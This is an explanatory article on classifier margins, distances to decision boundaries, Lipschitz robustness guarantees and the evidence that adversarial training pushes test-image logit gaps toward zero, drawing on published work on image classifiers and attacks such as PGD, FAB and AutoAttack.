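# Classifier margins and what adversarial training does to them

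## What is a classifier's margin, and what does its distribution show?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. It gives every class a score and picks the class with the highest score. The classifier's margin on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. The margin is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong, and its size is how far the gap between those two scores would have to shift to reverse the result. The margins over a test set form a distribution, usually shown as a histogram, which researchers often use to judge how confident the classifier is.

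Adversarial training aims to make classifiers harder to fool by training them on inputs that an attack has altered slightly to cause mistakes. Researchers have reported that margins cluster near zero after this training. This is compatible with more robust predictions because a margin measures a difference in scores. When that difference is small, the input distance, which is the size of the smallest change to the input that changes the prediction, can still be large.

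### From logits to margins

The last layer of a neural network classifier produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the outputs are positive and add up to one. Softmax keeps the classes in the same order, so the class with the highest logit also gets the highest probability.

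Write z_j for the logit of class j and y for the correct class. Then

logit margin = z_y − (the largest z_j among the classes j other than y).

If an input has logits 5, 3 and 0 for three classes and the first class is correct, the logit margin is 5 − 3 = 2. If the second class is correct, the margin is 3 − 5 = −2. The top-two gap is the largest logit minus the second largest, whichever class is correct, so it is 2 in both cases and can never be negative. Computing it doesn't require knowing the correct class, so it can be used on new inputs after a classifier goes into use, but it doesn't show whether the classifier's answer is right.

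The probability margin uses the same subtraction as the logit margin, but with softmax probabilities in place of logits. For this input, those probabilities are about 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006. The probability margin always lies between −1 and 1.

| Logits | Correct class | Logit margin | Top-two gap | Probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 0) | first | 2 | 2 | 0.76 |
| (5, 3, 0) | second | −2 | 2 | −0.76 |
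| (5, 3, 0) | third | −5 | 2 | −0.87 |
| (10, 6, 0) | first | 4 | 4 | 0.96 |

The last row doubles all the logits. This doubles the logit margin and raises the probability margin from 0.76 to 0.96, but the prediction stays the same. Doubling the logits would not change the prediction for any other input either, because the largest logit stays the largest.

Adding a constant to every logit changes neither the logit margin nor the probabilities, because both depend only on the differences between logits. Each difference is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so some papers give margins in "log-units". A difference of 2 means that one class gets e² ≈ 7.4 times the probability of the other. The probability margin also depends on classes outside the two being compared. With logits of 5, 3 and 3, the logit margin is still 2, but the probability margin drops to 0.68 because the third class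 takes a larger share of the probability. The probability margin also levels off near 1, so in a three-class problem logit margins of 10 and 20 give almost the same probability margin.

### Reading a histogram of margins

The share of examples to the left of zero is the classifier's error rate, ignoring ties. Two classes have nearly the same score for examples close to zero on either side, while the correct class scores much higher than any other for examples far to the right.

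Papers use different conventions for the margin. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) plots the logit margin with its sign reversed, under the name "logit margin loss", so errors appear on the right of its histograms. The paper also uses "logit margin" for the absolute value, which is large for both confident mistakes and confident correct predictions.

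Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, measured the top-two gap on three image classifiers, which gives a sense of its ordinary values. They study how classifiers are copied. Anyone who can query a classifier can train an imitation on the probabilities it returns, and one defence is to distort those probabilities. They needed the distribution of gaps because how much a prediction's probabilities can be distorted without changing the predicted class depends on its gap. The datasets are CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

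| Dataset | Accuracy | 10th percentile of gap | Median gap | 90th percentile of gap | Inputs with gap below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.70% | 3.9 | 14.4 | 21.0 | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.23% | 0.7 | 5.5 | 15.0 | 13.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 80.07% | 1.1 | 8.3 | 17.0 | 9.4% |

The gaps vary widely within each dataset. At the CIFAR-10 median, the top class gets about 1.8 million times the probability of the runner-up, while at the 10th percentile on CIFAR-100 it gets only about twice the probability. The Tiny-ImageNet network has larger gaps than the CIFAR-100 network despite having twice as many classes, so having more classes does not necessarily mean smaller gaps. Ullah and Khojasteh attribute this to the strength of the Tiny-ImageNet network, which was pretrained on a much larger image collection. That is plausible, but the two networks also differ in architecture and data,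 so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

The accuracy column matters because the top-two gap, even when large, doesn't show whether a prediction is correct. The CIFAR-100 network misclassifies almost 29% of images, but only 13.4% of its gaps are below 1. Even if all the images with those small gaps were misclassified, at least 15% of images would be misclassified with a gap of 1 or more. In a histogram of logit margins, those images would appear at −1 or below. Calibration describes how well a classifier's stated confidence matches its actual share of correct predictions.

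A network with larger margins than another isn't necessarily more decisive, because margins depend on the scale of each network's logits. Ullah and Khojasteh also tried dividing all logits by a constant, called the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature of 4 cuts every margin to a quarter of its size and squeezes the whole histogram toward zero, but accuracy doesn't change. The size of a margin can therefore be used to rank examples within one model, but only its sign can be compared between models unless the margins are first divided by a measure of each network's own scale.

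### Where the idea came from

In *Support-Vector Networks*, Cortes and Vapnik (1995) built a classifier that maximises the smallest margin in the training data. Their method, now better known as the support vector machine, separates two classes with a flat boundary, the set of points x where w·x + b = 0. Many such boundaries usually separate the training examples, and the method picks the one with the widest empty strip between the classes. Multiplying w and b by a constant changes the score w·x + b without moving the boundary, so the method fixes the scale by requiring every training example to score at least 1 in the direction of its own class. The strip then has width 2/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the vector w, so the shortest w gives the widest strip. Only the examples on the edges of the strip, called support vectors, determine the boundary. For data that no flat boundary can separate,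 Cortes and Vapnik added a "soft margin" that permits violations but penalises their total.

The smallest margin depends on only a few examples. In *Boosting the Margin*, Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998) examined the margins of all the examples to explain a puzzle about boosting. Boosting trains many simple classifiers one after another, each concentrating on the examples that earlier ones got wrong or only just got right, and then combines their votes. On a dataset of letters, the combined classifier made no training errors after five decision trees, but its test error kept falling, from 8.4% after five rounds to 3.1% after a thousand.

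Training error could fall no further, so it could not explain the improvement, but the margins could. In a vote, the margin is the share of votes for the correct label minus the largest share for any single wrong label. About 7.7% of the training examples had a margin below 0.5 after five rounds, and none did after a hundred. Schapire and colleagues supported this explanation with a theorem that, with high probability, the error on new data is at most the share of training examples with margins below some threshold, plus a term that grows as the threshold shrinks. The theorem is too loose to yield practical numbers, as they concede, but it gave a reason to care about the whole distribution of margins.

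The smallest margin and the rest of the distribution can also move in opposite directions. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, Wu and Yu (2019) trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and measured each margin as a distance to the boundary. During training, the smallest margin rose toward the support vector machine's value while the average margin fell. Both trends continued after the training error had reached zero.

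Support vector machines and votes have a natural scale, set by ‖w‖ and a total vote of one respectively, but the logits of a neural network do not. In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) trained AlexNet, an early image network, on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and again with random labels. A network that has memorised random labels has learned nothing it could apply to new images, yet the raw margin distributions of the two networks look similar. Bartlett and colleagues then divided the margins by what they call spectral complexity. This depends mainly on the product, over all layers, of the most that each layer's weights can stretch a vector. That product gives a Lipschitz constant for the network, an upper limit on how fast its output can change as its input changes. After the division, the margin distribution for random labels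 is visibly to the left of the one for true labels.

The normalisation comes out of a theorem much like the one for voting. For any threshold γ, the error on new data is at most

(share of training examples with margin at most γ) + (a term that grows with spectral complexity and shrinks as γ grows).

The bound also includes a smaller term that depends only on the number of examples and the level of certainty. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound of this type is invalid without the normalisation. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 1,000 makes every margin 1,000 times larger. The threshold γ can then be 1,000 times larger with the same share of examples below it, so an unnormalised second term shrinks to a thousandth of its size. Repeating this would falsely imply that any network that fits its training data makes almost no errors on new data, even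 a network that memorised random labels. When the second term includes spectral complexity, the factor of 1,000 appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

*Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) uses margins to predict the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a network's accuracy on its training data and on test data. Jiang and colleagues summarised the margin distribution at the input and at three hidden layers with a few statistics each, such as the median and quartiles, and fitted a linear formula that predicts the gap from them. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the predictions tracked the real gaps closely. In one example, three networks all had close to 100% training accuracy but scored 55.2%, 70.6% and 85.1% on test data, and their normalised margin distributions shift towards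 larger values in that order. These margins are approximate distances within each layer, not plain logit differences, and they exclude misclassified training examples. The result therefore supports using this kind of normalised margin, but gives little reason to judge a network by a histogram of raw logit differences.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

The theory above deals with new data from the same source as the training data, but an attacker chooses the input. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual definition of an adversarial example. The classifier assigns an input x to its correct class y, and the attacker may change x by at most a perturbation budget ε, under a chosen measure of distance between inputs. An adversarial example is any valid input within distance ε of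 x that the classifier assigns to a class other than y. The attacker therefore looks for a point within the budget where the logit margin is below zero.

For images, the most common distance is the ℓ∞ norm, which measures only the largest change to any single pixel value. A budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 lets the attacker change every colour value in the image at once, each by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, which combines the changes to all the pixels.

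Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work uses. Standard training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L small on unaltered examples. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class. Adversarial training replaces each example's loss with the worst loss the attacker could cause:

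minimise over θ: the average over examples (x, y) of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].

The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation trains the network against that attack. If the worst-case loss on an example is low enough, no allowed change to the example can make the network misclassify it.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training uses an approximation, usually projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at x or at a random point within the budget. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input to find which direction to move each pixel value to raise the loss. It moves every pixel value a small step in that direction, brings any value more than ε from its original back to that limit, and repeats. Training then updates the network's weights as usual on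 the altered images and repeats the procedure for the next batch.

To investigate how close PGD comes to the true maximum, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which they took as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. Croce and Hein later found cases where PGD fails badly, and one cause is the scale of the logits.

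Adding a constant to all logits leaves cross-entropy unchanged, but multiplying them by a constant changes it. When the logits are very large, the correct class gets a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein showed that huge margins had made a published CIFAR-10 defence look robust in this way. Nearly all the gradient entries were zero, and PGD made no progress. When Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant, which cannot change any prediction, PGD gave a much more accurate estimate of how weak the model was.

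To fix this, they had the attack maximise a loss that stays the same when all the logits are multiplied by the same positive number. In its basic form, the loss is the logit margin divided by the difference between the largest and third-largest logits, with the sign reversed. For logits of 5, 3 and 0 with the first class correct, the ratio before the sign change is 2/5 = 0.4. Doubling the logits to 10, 6 and 0 gives 4/10, which is also 0.4.

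Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a fixed test called AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with cross-entropy and one with the scale-free loss. The third, FAB, also uses the network's gradients, while the fourth, Square Attack, uses only its outputs. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, and in all but two cases it produced a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. For 13 models the drop was more than 10%. AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust classifiers, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

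Papers on adversarial training usually report two figures. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test examples that the classifier gets right, meaning those with a positive margin. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under attack within the budget, meaning those whose margin stays positive. Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value, because any real attack may miss a change that would fool the classifier. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses a related measure from learning theory, the "robust margin loss", which is the probability that an example's margin is at most γ after the worst allowed change. When γ is zero, this is the true robust error rate.

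*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects clean and robust accuracy for 186 models on RobustBench. The 98 models for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 average 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy. The most robust of them has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best classifier without adversarial training has 99.5% clean accuracy. For the most robust model, about 18% of test images therefore have a positive margin that a change within the budget can make negative.

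## What does it mean for an example to lie near a decision boundary?

An example can lie near a decision boundary in the sense that its logit margin is small, or in the sense that its distance to the boundary in input space is small. Papers on adversarial training often infer one from the other. Kanai and colleagues, for instance, take a small logit margin as a sign that a data point is close to the boundary. But the distance also depends on how quickly the scores change as the input changes.

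### Defining the boundary and the distance

Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, define the decision boundary as the set of inputs at which the classifier's decision is tied. Writing z_k(x) for the logit of class k at input x, the boundary is

D = { x : z_j(x) = z_k(x) = the largest logit at x, for two different classes j and k }.

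A tie between the second and third classes doesn't count, because it leaves the prediction alone. The input distance of x is the size of the smallest change that reaches this set:

d(x) = the minimum of ‖δ‖ over all changes δ for which x + δ lies in D.

*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) describes an example's distance to the decision boundary as the largest radius around the example within which the prediction stays constant. Robust accuracy at a budget ε is therefore the share of test examples that the classifier gets right and that lie farther than ε from the boundary.

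Definitions of the distance to a decision boundary differ in two details. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) measures the distance to the nearest point where the predicted class changes, whether or not the original prediction is correct. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) measures the distance to the nearest point where some other class at least ties with the correct one, so a misclassified image has a distance of zero. It also requires x + δ to be a valid image, with every pixel value in its permitted range, which can increase the distance but never reduce it.

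Rescaling the logits changes every margin but leaves every tie a tie, so no formula that uses the margin alone can give the distance.

### The linear case

A linear classifier shows what else the formula needs. Suppose there are two classes and each logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. The logit margin is then a weighted sum too,

m(x) = w·x + b,

where w is the correct class's weights minus the other class's weights. An attacker with a budget of ε in the ℓ∞ norm can add to each input value any amount δ_i between −ε and ε. This changes the margin by w·δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …, and the attacker can choose each term separately. The most damaging choice is δ_i = −ε where w_i is positive and δ_i = +ε where it is negative, so that each term equals −ε|w_i|. Adding these up gives

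worst-case margin = m(x) − ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The prediction holds while the worst-case margin is positive. Setting it to zero and solving for ε gives the distance:

d(x) = m(x) / ‖w‖₁.

Take the input x = (1, 0.1) and two classifiers with b = 0, both of which get it right.

| | Weights (4, 40) | Weights (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 8 | 2 |
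| ‖w‖₁ | 44 | 2 |
| Input distance (ℓ∞) | 0.18 | 1 |
| Worst-case margin at ε = 0.25 | −3 | 1.5 |

The first classifier has four times the margin of the second, but it is less safe here because an attacker with a budget of 0.25 can change its prediction but not the second's. Half of the first classifier's margin of 8 comes from the second input value, which is only 0.1 but has a weight of 40. Moving that value to −0.15 lowers the margin by 10, to −2, which changes the prediction.

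For a CIFAR-10 image, ‖w‖₁ is a sum over 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 weights, one for each input value. If every weight had a size of 0.01, ‖w‖₁ would be 30.7, and a budget of 8/255 could reduce the margin by up to 0.96, even though changing any single value could reduce it by at most about 0.0003.

The distance also depends on the norm. For the ℓ2 norm, the most damaging change points straight against w, and the divisor becomes ‖w‖₂, the ordinary length of w. The choice of norm can therefore change which of two classifiers has its boundary farther from an example. If both have a margin of 1, a classifier with weights (1, 1) has an ℓ∞ distance of 0.5 and an ℓ2 distance of 0.71, while one with weights (1.8, 0) has a distance of 0.56 in both norms.

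With more than two classes, each rival class has its own boundary with the predicted class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compute the distance to each boundary and take the smallest. The nearest boundary may not be the one with the class that has the second-highest logit. Suppose the logits are 5, 3 and 0, and the weight differences have a norm of 1 for the second class and 10 for the third. The boundary with the second class is 2/1 = 2 away, and the boundary with the third is 5/10 = 0.5 away. The logit margin is 2, the difference between the top two logits, so it doesn't reflect the third class, which an attacker would aim for.

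### From linear classifiers to networks

The last layer of a neural network is a linear classifier whose inputs, called features, are the outputs of the layer before it. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that if the weight vectors of every pair of classes are equally far apart, the top-two gap is proportional to the distance to the boundary in feature space, so a small margin means a short distance there. But an attacker changes pixels, and the earlier layers determine how far that change moves the features.

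To estimate the distance in pixels, Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, treated the network as linear in the neighbourhood of x. The gradient of a logit with respect to the input, written ∇z_k, gives the slope of that logit for each pixel value. A small change δ therefore alters logit k by about δ·∇z_k, and the difference between two gradients takes the place of w:

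estimated distance to class k = (z_y − z_k) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_k‖₁.

The numerator is the logit gap, which is the logit margin when k is the highest-scoring wrong class. The denominator, the gradient gap, can be small because both gradients are small or because they are nearly the same. In the second case, any change that lowers the correct class's logit also lowers class k's by about the same amount, so the attacker barely narrows the logit gap.

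Shafahi and colleagues tested the ratio by computing it for test images and finding the share with an estimated distance above ε, where ε is a fraction of the full range of pixel values. This share is the predicted accuracy under attack. They compared it with the measured accuracy under two attacks, one that raises the cross-entropy loss and one that works on the logits directly. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

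| Dataset and training | ε | Predicted accuracy | Measured, cross-entropy attack | Measured, logit attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 0.3 | 0.0% | 7.05% | 0.23% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.3 | 56.73% | 95.25% | 95.41% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 8/255 | 0.0% | 13.33% | 10.64% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 8/255 | 54.97% | 56.22% | 55.57% |

For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the prediction is within about a point of the measurements. For the adversarially trained MNIST network, it is almost 39 points too low, which seems inconsistent with the paper's description of it as a good ballpark approximation. The MNIST budget is nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 one, and a straight-line approximation can be further off over a longer distance. On MNIST, the slope at the image was evidently steeper than the slope along most of the way to the boundary, so the ratio underestimated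 the distance to the boundary.

The close match on CIFAR-10 also depends on the choice of attack. Shafahi and colleagues derived the ratio for a single-step attack. In the same paper, they report that adversarial training reaches an accuracy of about 47% under iterative attacks, so the prediction of 55% is too high for those attacks.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, checked linear estimates of this kind against boundary points they computed directly. They trained a 12-layer network to distinguish ships from planes in CIFAR-10, using 200 numbers that summarise each image instead of its pixels. For each image, they used optimisation software to search for the closest input at which the network scored both classes equally. The search isn't guaranteed to find the closest point, but different algorithms almost always found the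 same one.

When the boundary was closer than 0.01 (in the ℓ2 norm), the linear estimate was about half the true distance. When the boundary was farther away, the estimate was sometimes too small by a factor of 20 or more. The direction of the gradient was more useful than the estimated length. The distance along that direction to the point where the classes tied was, on average, 1.06 times the distance to the closest point found, although for 7% of the data the path left the set of valid images first. This was one small network with an unusual activation function, so I would not expect the same factors elsewhere. The source of the error is general, though, because the linear estimate uses the slope at a single point.

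### A radius that no attack can beat

A guarantee has to allow for the steepest slope an attacker could meet anywhere, which a Lipschitz constant measures. For a differentiable function with a single output, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the constant as the largest size of the function's gradient over all inputs.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, turn such a constant into a safe radius. Suppose that when the input moves by δ, the whole vector of logits moves by at most L‖δ‖₂. The most efficient way to use up the margin is to lower the correct logit by some amount a and raise a rival by the same amount. This removes 2a from the margin, and the logit vector moves by √(a² + a²) = √2·a. Since √2·a can't exceed L‖δ‖₂, the margin can't fall by more than √2·L‖δ‖₂. No change smaller than

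m(x) / (√2·L)

can therefore make the network misclassify x. In the ℓ∞ version that Kanai and colleagues use, each logit has its own Lipschitz constant, and the prediction is safe if the margin is at least ε times the sum of two of them: the correct class's constant and the largest among the classes. For a two-class linear classifier, one can apply the same reasoning to the margin itself. Its Lipschitz constant in the ℓ∞ norm is exactly ‖w‖₁, so the safe radius equals the true distance.

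The guarantee is only that the prediction stays the same. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) observe in *Lipschitz Thinking* that if a network is confidently wrong, the same calculation on the gap between its top two scores shows only that it stays wrong throughout the radius. They also note that nearly every feed-forward network built from standard layers has some Lipschitz constant, but its value is unknown after ordinary training. Without that value, a large margin does not guarantee any resistance to attack.

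*LiST* (2026) states that computing the exact constant is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm for it is known. The usual substitute is the product that Bartlett and colleagues used to normalise margins, which multiplies together the most that each layer can stretch a vector. This product is a valid upper limit, but it assumes that the direction one layer stretches most feeds into the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer can stretch a vector tenfold, so the product is 100, but the two layers together leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

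Activation functions add to the problem. ReLU, the most common one, passes positive values through and replaces negative values with zero, so its slope stays between 0 and 1. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the product does not really use this limit, because it must hold for any activation function whose Lipschitz constant is 1.

Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how much each simplification loosens the guarantee for a small image network with ordinary training. They estimated that the product of the layers' constants was 39.9 times the network's true constant. Using one constant for the whole input space, instead of one for the neighbourhood of each image, loosened the guarantee by another factor of 1.13. Even the neighbourhood constant gave a radius 1.82 times smaller than the changes that an attack found. These factors multiply to about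 80, which agrees with the ratio between the median guaranteed radius of 0.012 and the attack's median of 0.97. Almost all of the looseness came from multiplying the layers' constants. The split is approximate because they could estimate the true constants only from the steepest gradients they found.

Training the same network to enlarge the guaranteed radius raised the median radius to 1.02, and successful attacks then needed changes only 1.72 times as large as the guaranteed radius. On a typical image, changes of the size that fooled the ordinary network provably fail to fool this one.

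Another approach is to build the network so that the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants is an accurate bound for the whole network. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) do this in *LipNeXt* by using layers whose weight matrices preserve the length of every vector. No layer stretches its input, so the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and its margins translate directly into guaranteed distances from the decision boundary. They scaled this design to between one and two billion parameters.

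Even a known Lipschitz constant doesn't guarantee that margins rank examples by their distance from the decision boundary. As Ngnawé and colleagues note, the constant limits how large the margin can be at a given distance, but sets no lower limit. An example far from the boundary can therefore have a smaller margin than one close to it.

### Measuring the distance with attacks

Finding the exact distance is NP-hard for a neural network, so researchers estimate it with attacks that search for the smallest change that alters the predicted class. This estimate is an upper bound on the distance, because the attack may have missed a smaller change. The Lipschitz guarantee gives a lower bound.

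DeepFool, the attack of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, applies the linear formula repeatedly:

1. Replace the network by its linear approximation at the current point.
2. Compute the distance to the boundary with each rival class and pick the nearest.
3. Move to that boundary, and start again from the new point if the prediction is still the same.

In the ℓ∞ version of DeepFool, the length of the first step is the logit gap divided by the gradient gap. Later steps correct for the curvature that this ratio doesn't account for. At the end, DeepFool lengthens the total change by 2% to make sure the example crosses the boundary.

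The estimated distance to a decision boundary can depend heavily on the attack used to measure it. On one CIFAR-10 network, the average change that DeepFool needed was 2.3% of the image's own ℓ2 length, while a one-step attack needed 12%. The one-step attack would therefore have put the boundary about five times too far away. However, DeepFool is greedy, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that it may not find the smallest change. It stops at the first crossing, and its steps aren't constrained to stay close to the original image.

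Croce and Hein's Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack adds a pull towards the original image. At each step, it projects both the current point and the original image onto the approximate boundary, then moves to a weighted average of the two projections. Once the prediction changes, the attack moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues from there to look for smaller changes to the image. A final search looks for the crossing point on the line between the best result and the original. The attack can also restart from random points nearby.

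Across six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with five ℓ2 budgets for each, robust accuracy averaged 56.1% when measured with DeepFool and 35.6% when measured with FAB using 100 restarts. In the worst case, DeepFool's estimate was 91.4 percentage points higher than the best attack's. On a set of larger photographs, however, PGD found slightly more adversarial examples than FAB in both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms.

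Very large logits can make PGD on the cross-entropy loss miss adversarial examples, but they don't affect FAB. Multiplying all the logits by a constant multiplies the logit gap and the gradient gap equally, so their ratio stays the same, and so does FAB's result. On one CIFAR-10 network with very large logits, Croce and Hein measured an accuracy of 90.2% under PGD and 0.3% under FAB.

Ngnawé and colleagues used FAB to estimate distances for a collection of robust classifiers. To check the estimates, they compared each classifier's share of correctly classified images with an estimated distance above 8/255 to the robust accuracy that AutoAttack measured. The two differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100. This agreement supports the estimates, but AutoAttack includes a version of FAB, so the check isn't fully independent, and both methods can miss the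 same small changes.

### Close in one direction, far in most others

The input distance is measured in the worst direction. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compared this direction with random ones. They trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and attacked each image to find a small change that fooled the network. For each image where the attack succeeded, they then tried 2,000 random changes, with sizes up to a chosen multiple of the attack's size.

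The typical network classified 95.8% of test images correctly, and the attack could fool it on about 90%. Of those vulnerable images, random changes up to twice the size of the attack fooled the network on only 0.17%, even with 2,000 attempts per image. The share rose to 2.57% at five times the size and 40.57% at ten times.

Geometry explains most of this. If the boundary is flat, only the part of a change that points straight towards it brings the image closer. In a space with n dimensions, a random change typically has about 1/√n of its length in any given direction. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, and √3,072 is about 55, so a random change ten times as long as the distance to the boundary usually covers less than a fifth of that distance. It is also as likely to move the image away from the boundary as towards it. Sutton and colleagues prove that the chance of a random change crossing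 a flat boundary shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

However, the real boundaries near these images can't all be flat at the measured distances. With a flat boundary, fewer than one in ten million random changes of up to ten times the distance would cross it, so 2,000 attempts would almost never succeed. The 40.57% success rate means that the boundary curves towards many of the images, that other parts of it lie nearby, or that the attack overestimated some of the distances. Even so, a classifier can label an image correctly through thousands of random changes and still misclassify it after a much smaller, deliberate one.

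## Does adversarial training push the margins of test examples toward zero?

Adversarial training shrinks the margins of unaltered test images in the small-image experiments that have measured them, and on two datasets the gaps between the top two classes cluster at zero. On training images, the effect depends on how long the network has trained and whether an attack has altered the images.

Three papers supply most of the direct evidence. Shafahi and colleagues plotted logit gaps before and after adversarial training. Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, followed the gaps through 200 epochs, an epoch being one pass through the training data. Kanai and colleagues plotted margins to find out why some variants of adversarial training, which give hard examples more weight, do badly against AutoAttack.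 The papers differ in what they plot:

| Paper | Dataset | Quantity | Images | Clean accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | MNIST | Correct logit minus a rival's | Test, unaltered | 98.8% |
| Shafahi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Correct logit minus a rival's | Test, unaltered | 87.25% |
| Seguin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Top-two gap | Test and training, unaltered | 74.0% |
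| Seguin and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | Top-two gap | Unaltered | 49.1% |
| Kanai and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Logit margin, sign reversed | Training, attacked | 81.6% |

All the CIFAR networks trained against an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The MNIST budget was 0.3.

### How many small gaps are normal

Even without adversarial training, some images have two classes almost tied. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, derived this from a simple model in which a network's logits are independent random draws from one distribution. The chance that the runner-up lands within a small distance t of the top logit is then roughly proportional to t. The histogram of top-two gaps therefore starts at some positive height at zero and is roughly flat there. For the third-highest logit to be that close as well, two logits have to land in the same narrow range, so the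 chance is proportional to t². In general, the density of the difference Δ between the highest and the j-th highest logit behaves near zero like

C · Δ^(j − 2),

where C depends on the network. For the top-two gap, j is 2 and the density is a constant.

The logits of a trained network are not independent, and the measured exponents for lower-ranked logits deviate from the formula. But for the top-two gap, Cubuk and colleagues measured an exponent of about zero on every network and dataset they studied, including networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Having some gaps near zero is therefore not evidence of adversarial training. The relevant measures are the share of gaps near zero and whether the histogram peaks there. In Ullah and Khojasteh's standard CIFAR-10 network, only 2.4% of gaps were below 1.

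### Gaps on test images

Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training shifted the distribution of logit gaps toward smaller values on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They had expected the gaps to grow, since an attacker has more to overcome when the correct class has a bigger lead. The gradient gap fell by more than the logit gap, so the estimated input distance still rose.

The networks also differed in the attack used in training. One trained on unaltered images, one against a weak attack of two PGD steps, and one against a strong attack of 40 steps on MNIST or seven on CIFAR-10. Stronger attacks shrank the logits themselves more. This shrinkage explains only part of the fall in the gaps, so the correct logit and the others must also have moved closer together relative to their size.

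Seguin and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, with and without adversarial training, three times each from different random starting points. They used PGD with 10 steps as the training attack, then measured robust accuracy with the first two attacks in AutoAttack.

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 94.5% | 0.0% |
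| CIFAR-10, adversarial (epoch 40) | 74.0% | 41.5% |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 76.1% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial (epoch 40) | 49.1% | 19.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the histogram of gaps between the top two class scores is a nearly symmetric hump far from zero after standard training. After adversarial training, it peaks at zero and has a tail to the right, with few gaps above five. CIFAR-100 shows the same contrast, although the standard network's gaps are smaller than on CIFAR-10, probably because the task is harder.

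The shape of the histogram is better evidence than the small number of gaps above five, because logit scales differ between networks and the adversarially trained network might just have smaller logits. Dividing every logit by four would move a hump centred on 12 to 3 and make it narrower, but the hump would still be symmetric and its peak well away from zero relative to its width. Rescaling can't turn that hump into a distribution that is highest at zero and trails off to the right.

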